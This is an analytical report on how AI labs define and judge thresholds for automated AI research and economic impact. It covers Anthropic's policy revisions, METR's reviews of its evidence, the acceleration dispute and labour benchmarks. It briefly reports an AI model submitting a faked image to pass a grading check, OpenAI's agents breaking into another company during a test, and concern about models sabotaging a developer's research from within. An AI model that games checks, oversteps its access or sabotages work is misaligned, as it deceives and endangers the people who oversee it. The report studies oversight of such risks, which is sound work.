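Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, passing replication tasks no longer led automatically to stronger safeguards. The new threshold was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher or to speed up AI progress dramatically. Software tasks of two to eight hours became a checkpoint, at which Anthropic would prepare better security and start testing for more serious capabilities.

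Anthropic said it had adopted the replication threshold so that it had something in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that a model at that level did not need ASL-3. It was more worried about automated AI research, because capabilities could then improve too fast for anyone to evaluate them.

In its list of changes, Anthropic judged that the old line was too low, but it gave no experiment or risk estimate to support this and didn't report that a model was about to cross the line. The 2023 policy lends the judgment some support, since it already said that a model at this level would be unlikely to survive in the real world. But one outside reader had complained that Anthropic was treating the 50 percent line as a mere early warning in its May 2024 test report, months before it changed the policy.

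The change delayed the trigger considerably. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent task horizon of about 12 hours, so it would very probably have passed a test that required one success in ten on tasks of two to eight hours. Anthropic still judged that it could not replace an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic's checkpoint called for "a wide range" of these tasks but didn't specify a success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 was past the checkpoint if the required success rate was 50 percent, but well short of it if the rate was 80 percent.

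### The same line with lighter duties

In March 2025 Anthropic split its research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered replacing an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said this clarified which capabilities would need more than ASL-3.

It also settled how much security AI R&D-4 would require. The October version had left this open, saying that Anthropic expected to need protection against government hackers, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. Anthropic now required that protection only at AI R&D-5. For AI R&D-4, it required ASL-3 security and a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from misaligned models. So once ASL-3 was in place, crossing AI R&D-4 would add only the written case.

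In May 2025 Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was a model sabotaging the company's work from within, which doesn't require theft. That is a reasonable argument about theft, and Anthropic had ruled out AI R&D-4 for its new model, Claude Opus 4. But someone who read only the threshold's wording would have missed both changes.

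### February 2026

The next change came when Anthropic's models were much closer to the threshold. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that ruling out AI R&D-4 with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The report resembles the written case that crossing the threshold would have required, so Anthropic took on part of the duty without declaring that the threshold had taken effect.

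Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, whose threshold for AI research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A threshold is a poor trigger if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and Anthropic had openly described that problem before the change. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it.

But the 2024 policy already had a rule for such doubt. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Applied strictly, that rule means uncertainty calls for stronger safeguards. Whether Anthropic had met its burden of proof therefore depended on how good its evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 was.

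### How companies test for a job

No benchmark covers everything a researcher does, so companies combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI starts with automated tests, such as its set of 41 research bugs, that have indicative cutoffs. It can add "deep dives", such as expert consultations or outside evaluations. A group of company leaders then recommends a decision based on "holistic judgment", and OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the recommendation.

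Google DeepMind also looks at whether AI has sped up its own research. When it tests for misuse, it has to allow for attackers who work harder than its testers to get results. It doesn't expect anyone to work harder than Google at using AI for AI research, so its own experience is unusually good evidence on this question. This is also a reason to ask a company's researchers what a model can do.

Anthropic's main evidence on the autonomy of Claude Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees, because most of its automated tests of autonomy had saturated. The employees assessed whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic concluded from this and other evidence in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low.

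### METR's review of the evidence

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Its most basic objection was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 percent. All 16 could have thought the chance was 40 percent, and the result would still have looked unanimously reassuring.

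This matters more because Anthropic had to show that the model was well short of the threshold, and answers to this question could show only that employees thought it probably fell short.

Five of the 16 employees at first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

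Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. METR dropped this point from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The wording of the survey may have pushed answers in the same direction. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this framing and the small sample minor problems. It gave more weight to its own earlier experiments, which had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. If most employees misjudge this in the same way, a larger sample wouldn't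 correct the error.

METR advised Anthropic to survey more people in neutral language and to let them state any probability, or at least to add an option such as "less than 1 percent". It also suggested tracking earlier signs of progress, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on AI research.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the original report, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It had run its own evaluations, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. Much of METR's reassurance came from this public use, but a company doesn't have that evidence yet when it decides whether to release a model. METR began its official review in March, after the model was public.

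The review also had limits as a form of oversight. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions and let METR say publicly that it was doing a review. METR wants future agreements to let a company redact sensitive details but not block a review entirely.

### Vague wording and interested judges

A threshold written as a job description is open to interpretation, and the company interpreting it usually has a product to release. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman" research scientist differs from the narrow superhuman skills that models already have. The post also objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5. METR did test the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for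 self-improvement risk.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds a similar weakness there, a reliance on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". Google DeepMind may also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the main level and that the risks are acceptable. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company could also do it to explain away a warning it didn't want, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

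A dispute over hacking in July 2026 showed how differently people can interpret the same threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". After OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if this didn't cross it. The article also reported the view that crossing it might require a more severe flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system.

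OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 only High. The following month, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next model. The wording could support either rating, but a company that acts when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold will act earlier than one that waits for proof.

Companies can also change what a threshold requires. OpenAI's April 2025 policy revision allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under such a clause, the effect of a company's threshold depends on what its least careful competitor does. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

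### Would a precise test be better?

Companies could answer these complaints by replacing the job description with a test that outsiders can score. Anthropic replied in 2024 that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or give a warning far too early. Its best tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve each one was impractical.

Its own replication test is good evidence for this, because a regulator could have scored all five tasks exactly and still learned little about replication. In the worm task, the machines had passwords like "password", so success was weak evidence that a model could survive against people trying to stop it. The programming task tested a skill that millions of harmless programs require.

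This reply justifies changing the tests as models improve, but not leaving the decision to the developer. A company could keep the job description as its threshold and commit in advance to who will judge whether a model meets it, what evidence they will see and how sure they must be that it doesn't. For a survey, the company could require a set number of researchers, chosen by an outside evaluator, to give a median estimate below 1 percent for the chance that the model meets the threshold. That would still depend on human judgment, but the company could not choose the standard after seeing the answers.

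A threshold can also take effect too late even when its job description is well chosen. METR gives the example of AI systems that write all the code, run every experiment and analyze the results while people choose the direction of research. Those people would still have jobs, so AI research would not be fully automated. But AI progress could still become much faster and create the same dangers that the thresholds for full automation are meant to prevent.

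## Acceleration: Anthropic's threshold of doubled AI progress and the dispute over whether it was crossed

An acceleration threshold covers that situation because it measures how fast AI improves, regardless of how much of the work people still do. Anthropic adopted its current one in February 2026. The version that took effect on July 8 sets the cutoff at AI progress twice as fast as its earlier pace, with the speedup plausibly due to AI automating the research. In August, Anthropic reported that it had not reached that pace. On November 5, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and five days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

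### What has to double

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost. This is much harder than the previous policy's cutoff, which was replacing one entry-level researcher.

The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest one that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

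Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute triples in a normal year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, so the rate of progress has doubled when effective compute grows 81-fold in a single year. Anthropic notes that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

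This wording leaves Anthropic to choose how to measure progress, which baseline period to use, and how to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Each choice can change whether the threshold counts as crossed.

The policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming an index. Anthropic's main public measure is AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's zero and point size are arbitrary, but they don't affect the ratio between two rates of progress. But comparing the rates requires assuming that a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If points are easier to gain near the top, steady progress will look like acceleration.

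*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's jump in capability, suggests that Anthropic may optimize more for the internal tests in AECI than for public ones. That would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's, but it would affect the measured acceleration only if the extra optimization had grown over time.

The choice of baseline matters because progress looks faster when compared with a slow period. To avoid this, Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period without significant help from AI, but it is unclear when such help began. In METR's (2026) survey on the use of AI tools, respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold by March 2025. If Anthropic's researchers had similar gains, a baseline that includes 2025 reflects some help from AI, and the ratio of later progress to that baseline understates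 AI's full effect.

The condition on how much of the speedup must be due to AI is loose, since neither "plausible" nor "substantially" sets a percentage. If progress doubled and AI accounted for 60 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace only 1.6-fold, but the threshold would arguably still be crossed. Requiring AI by itself to have doubled the pace is therefore a stricter test than the policy's.

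### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and its August report covered its models as of July 15. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration and had an internal model that appeared stronger than Claude Mythos, but that the company was not slowing development broadly. The public report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

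METR read a private version of the report, which was closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

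METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

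By then Anthropic had started telling investors about the threshold. In the first filing for its public share offering, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On November 10 it removed the statement about current models and said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

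In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, published one day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

Zinner defends this use of forecasts. Benchmark scores measure finished models, so a company that waited for them to show a faster trend would always act after the research behind that trend was over. But the filing names no future models and gives no size or date for the acceleration Anthropic expects. Outsiders could at least argue with Anthropic's August estimate, whereas they have almost nothing to test the November one against.

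### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, head count and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

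Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures behind this judgment. The table compares them with the cutoff.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Compared with a cutoff of 2 |
|---|---|---|
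| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | just below |
| AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | central value below, interval on both sides |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | either side |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 | below |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | roughly level |

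The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow for a policy decision because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions of the analysis fit the data about equally well.

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the baseline is too low and the real speed-up is smaller. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison between companies misleading. A third possibility is that Anthropic had a slow period before late 2025. All three concern the baseline, and Anthropic's policy requires a stricter one than METR used. If any stretch of three model generations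 between March 2024 and October 2025 was faster than that period's average, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9.

Including unreleased models made the acceleration look more like a lasting trend. Anthropic had earlier fitted a line to its leading models, rising 13.6 AECI points a year, and found Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterward, was only about one point above the line. The public models alone could therefore suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that newer internal models don't fit that account, and that adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

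METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. A single large model can outperform its predecessors just because its developer spent more on training, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this as a possible explanation for Mythos Preview. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the overall acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent. If these shares add up, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate.

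This is METR's subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. Brinsa reports that one researcher credited AI and told METR that staff now tested many ideas that once hadn't seemed worth a day or two of programming. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Head count is one of the causes that the policy excludes from the threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

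Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's reports, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about acceleration. This included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

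AECI is therefore the part of the case that readers can see, but METR relied on it less than its prominence suggests. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted case is stronger than the published one. METR is more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them.

METR took no payment for the work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that point.

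An outside evaluator can make up for some of this secrecy. METR, for example, could disclose when a finding depended on hidden material. But a trigger based on confidential research metrics will always be harder to check than one based on a published benchmark.

### Cotra's argument: a small ratio hides a large speed-up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a far larger increase in how fast researchers work. She concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

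Her argument starts from METR's finding that overall progress has doubled, and assumes that AI is responsible. She then separates progress into its two sources:

effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute

A compute multiplier is a better algorithm or design that has the same effect as adding compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, multipliers must supply all of the extra progress. In the policy's example, effective compute must grow 81-fold in a year while training compute still grows 3-fold, so multipliers must supply a factor of 81 / 3 = 27. They normally supply a factor of 3 a year, so researchers must make three years' worth of improvements in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

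The result depends on how much of normal progress comes from algorithms. They have to improve three times as fast if they supply half, as in this example, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next she asks how much more labor this takes. Finding a compute multiplier requires researchers and also compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, in which the two are about equally important:

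rate of discovery ∝ √labor × √experiment compute

With no extra compute for experiments, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times, so her estimate at this step is 4 to 9. The estimate depends heavily on the weight given to labor.

| Weight of labor in the formula | Labor needed to double discovery | Labor needed to triple discovery |
|---|---|---|
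| Two-thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| One-half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| One-third | 8 times | 27 times |

Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each month at the new pace takes more effort than the month before. Hiring and compute grew fast enough to offset this at the old pace, but not at the new one. She thinks that after several months of accelerated progress, the labor speed-up may need to be about tenfold, though it could be much more or less.

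She imagines each researcher reading, thinking and typing ten times faster, and so doing ten days of work in one. This differs from giving each researcher the output of a ten-person team, because ten people get in one another's way.

If Cotra is roughly right, a threshold of doubled progress takes effect late. Under her assumptions, researchers who work twice as fast find compute multipliers about 1.4 times as fast, which makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast if algorithms account for half of it. A policy with a threshold of doubled researcher speed would take effect at that point, long before Anthropic's. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible.

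### Do researchers really work ten times faster?

Cotra finds some support in what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls in October, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In METR's survey, the median reported change in speed was threefold, but the median reported change in the value of work was only 1.4 to 2 times. This is partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which are often worth less.

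Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but added that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model he tried. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good, and as concise, as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagreed with him.

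Outside estimates from earlier in the year were far below tenfold. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic some months later. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely that spring. It defined a fourfold speed-up as AI tools being as valuable to a company as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI.

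These estimates are hard to reconcile with METR's. In Cotra's formula, a labor speed-up of 1.6 raises overall progress by only about 13 percent, yet METR's figure of 1.9 covers the whole period since October 2025. Some of the difference may come from the other factors that METR thinks were important at first. The outside estimates may also have been too low, the newest internal models may have made a large difference within a few months, or overall progress may not have doubled. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. If the true speed-up were closer to 1.4, METR's estimate would be too high, and so would Cotra's tenfold figure.

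Bottlenecks may also limit how much AI progress gains from faster researchers. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a long training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail. Cotra's formula only partly accounts for this, because in it extra labor always helps, though with diminishing returns. A company that had run out of compute for experiments might gain almost nothing from faster researchers.

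*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is directly relevant to the policy's last condition, that the trend should lead to even more acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted some material, including the details about bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

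### What crossing the line requires

The threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training or hold back a model. Its plan has several parts, most of them about security and oversight inside the company:

- Anthropic will complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers.
- It will log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or models.
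- It will run systematic assessments of Claude's behavior, and examine the model's internal workings as part of them.
- Its own testers should become better at getting around Claude's safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs together.
- It will publish its progress on all of this in Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

The policy also says that every developer should, at this point, make a strong argument that outsiders, insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security that can withstand the strongest governments' hackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone, because a rival that ignored it could set the pace of AI development instead.

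Outside review is the most concrete new duty. If a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging the risk, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a version with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer publishes an assessment, including a view on whether the redactions were reasonable. But the reviewer can't publish confidential information, so the review would not have made public the evidence missing from METR's reports.

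The policy does require a delay if Anthropic has built or is about to build a model above the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and release until it has done so or has lost its lead. The duty therefore depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals as well as on its own models.

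Because these duties are light, declaring the threshold met too early would mostly lead to extra security work and more outside review. That makes a decision based on forecasts easier to accept. It also means that much of the argument over 1.9 or 2.0 was about a threshold that changes less than its name suggests. In its November 10 filing, Anthropic was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

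### The delay of November 30

Anthropic took a more costly step twenty days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (November 2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, but would continue smaller-scale research. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

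Amodei said the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. The policy's plan for the threshold includes both aims but doesn't call for a delay or a waiting period. The clause about having a lead could require a delay, but only with clear evidence that no competitor was close. The steps are therefore better understood as a separate decision than as the threshold taking effect. When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, it still listed the July version as current, so it had not written either step into its rules.

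The announcement was also a change of course. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

The 14-day wait applies most directly to acceleration, because it briefly keeps a new model from helping to build its successor. It needs no index, baseline or estimate of AI's share, and it takes effect with each new frontier model, whether progress is 1.4 or three times as fast as before. The training delay may have little effect. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

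## Economic share: counting the work AI can do or already does

Economic share covers all paid work, whereas acceleration covers only the research that improves AI. The share of work AI can do may be far larger than the share it does. For example, an accountant may own software that could prepare most of her clients' tax returns, use it for only a few, and still be paid for all of them. A policy therefore has to specify whether it counts work AI could do, work people use AI for, or work people are no longer paid to do because AI has taken it over.

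### How the unit changes the answer

Policymakers also have to specify what a policy counts. Suppose a job consists of six short tasks and four long ones, and AI can do only the short ones.

| | Tasks | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six 2-hour tasks at $30 an hour | 6 | 12 | $360 |
| Four 7-hour tasks at $60 an hour | 4 | 28 | $1,680 |
| AI's share | 60% | 30% | 18% |

AI's share of the work exceeds a 50 percent cutoff when measured by tasks but is well below it when measured by hours or wages. If AI did the four long tasks instead, its share would be 40 percent of tasks, 70 percent of hours and 82 percent of wages, and the results would be reversed.

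The share of tasks is the easiest of the three to manipulate, because it depends on how someone divides the job into tasks. If an employer lists each 7-hour task as seven 1-hour tasks, the job has 34 tasks and AI's share of them drops from 60 to 18 percent, while its shares of hours and wages stay the same.

Counting wages has a different weakness, because AI can lower them. If competition from AI cut pay for the short tasks to $10 an hour, AI's share of wages would fall from 18 to 7 percent even though it was doing the same work. A policy that counts wages should use pay rates from before AI could do the task.

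### Work AI could do

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of what AI could do across many occupations. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. These occupations have the largest total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. A task typically comes with reference files and asks for a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

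Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in October 2025 on a public set of 220 tasks. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Developers have since replaced every model in that comparison, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably score well above 50 percent.

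Even then, the score would not show that AI could do half the work in those occupations. The benchmark has the same number of tasks for each occupation, however many people work in it. The tasks leave out manual work, conversations with colleagues and anything that needs a company's own software. They also give the model all the background it needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less background. Small choices also change the score. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work carefully raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, about twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.1's win rate and a 50 percent cutoff.

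*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5 percent of them. In the same month, GDPval put the best model at 47.6 percent. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human reviewers decide whether the result is at least as good as what the client got from a professional.

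Scores have risen quickly from that low base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of about 16 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise comes from the software around the models. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, a second agent now reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for corrections. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while the other models were limited to $50.

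The choice of unit also affects scores on the index, which counts projects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, but a few very long projects raised the average to 28.9. An agent that could complete only the shorter half of the projects would score 50 percent by projects but at most 20 percent by hours.

### Why the two tests disagree

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval asks mostly for the documents that office workers produce, which suits language models. Many of the freelance projects need specialized design software and may call for a 3D model or an animation. The projects are also about four times as long on average, which leaves more room for mistakes, and one bad part can make the whole delivery unacceptable to a client.

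*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) shows how much the measured share of work AI can do depends on whether a test gives partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65 percent of the available points on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. That score doesn't mean they can do two-thirds of the job, because an employer who needs a finished graphic or a sound research plan can't use one that is only partly right.

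These tests are expensive because people have to grade them. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI graders for its index, and 新智元 reports that they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model. A regulator who used AI graders to save money could conclude that an AI system had crossed a 15 percent cutoff when its true figure was 6 percent.

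### Work people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index measures use directly. An automated system sorts a sample of conversations with Claude by work task without revealing what anyone wrote. The *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers one week in February. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the sample included a million conversations. Coding made up 35 percent of use, and the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, down from 24 percent three months earlier.

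The index also separates automation, where the user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user and the AI work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. By February 2026, the share classed as augmentation had risen slightly on both.

All of these are shares of Claude's use, so they can't show how much of the economy's work AI does. If every customer used Claude twice as much next year for the same mix of tasks, every percentage in the index would stay the same. To calculate an economic share from the index, researchers would need to know how much of each task people do without AI and how much they do with other companies' models.

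Anthropic has also started surveying Claude users. Enterprise DNA, a training company, reports from the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index that about half of some 9,700 respondents said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. The respondents had all chosen to use Claude, so they are a poor guide to workers in general, and they were describing what AI could do rather than what it was already doing. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also introduced a higher sampling rate and a new way to classify conversations. As with the Artificial Analysis index, such changes in method could move a figure across a cutoff.

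### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

A company has much better data about its own work, but two measures of Claude's share of the work at Anthropic fall on opposite sides of a 50 percent cutoff. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision.

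The two figures measure different roles. When an engineer decides what to build, has Claude write it and reviews the result, the code counts toward Claude's share, but the engineer still leads the work. Claude is also weaker at choosing a direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on picking the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

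Neither figure shows that Claude has taken work away from anyone. Infobae also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much code themselves as they did in 2024, their share would be only about 2 percent of the new total. Most of Claude's code may be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

The figures also depend on definitions that outsiders can't check. In June, The Next Web's headline put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at 80 percent, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* was based on the same essay. The 26 percent estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. It was under 1 percent in February, so a cutoff that looks distant on this measure could be only months away.

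### Work AI has taken over

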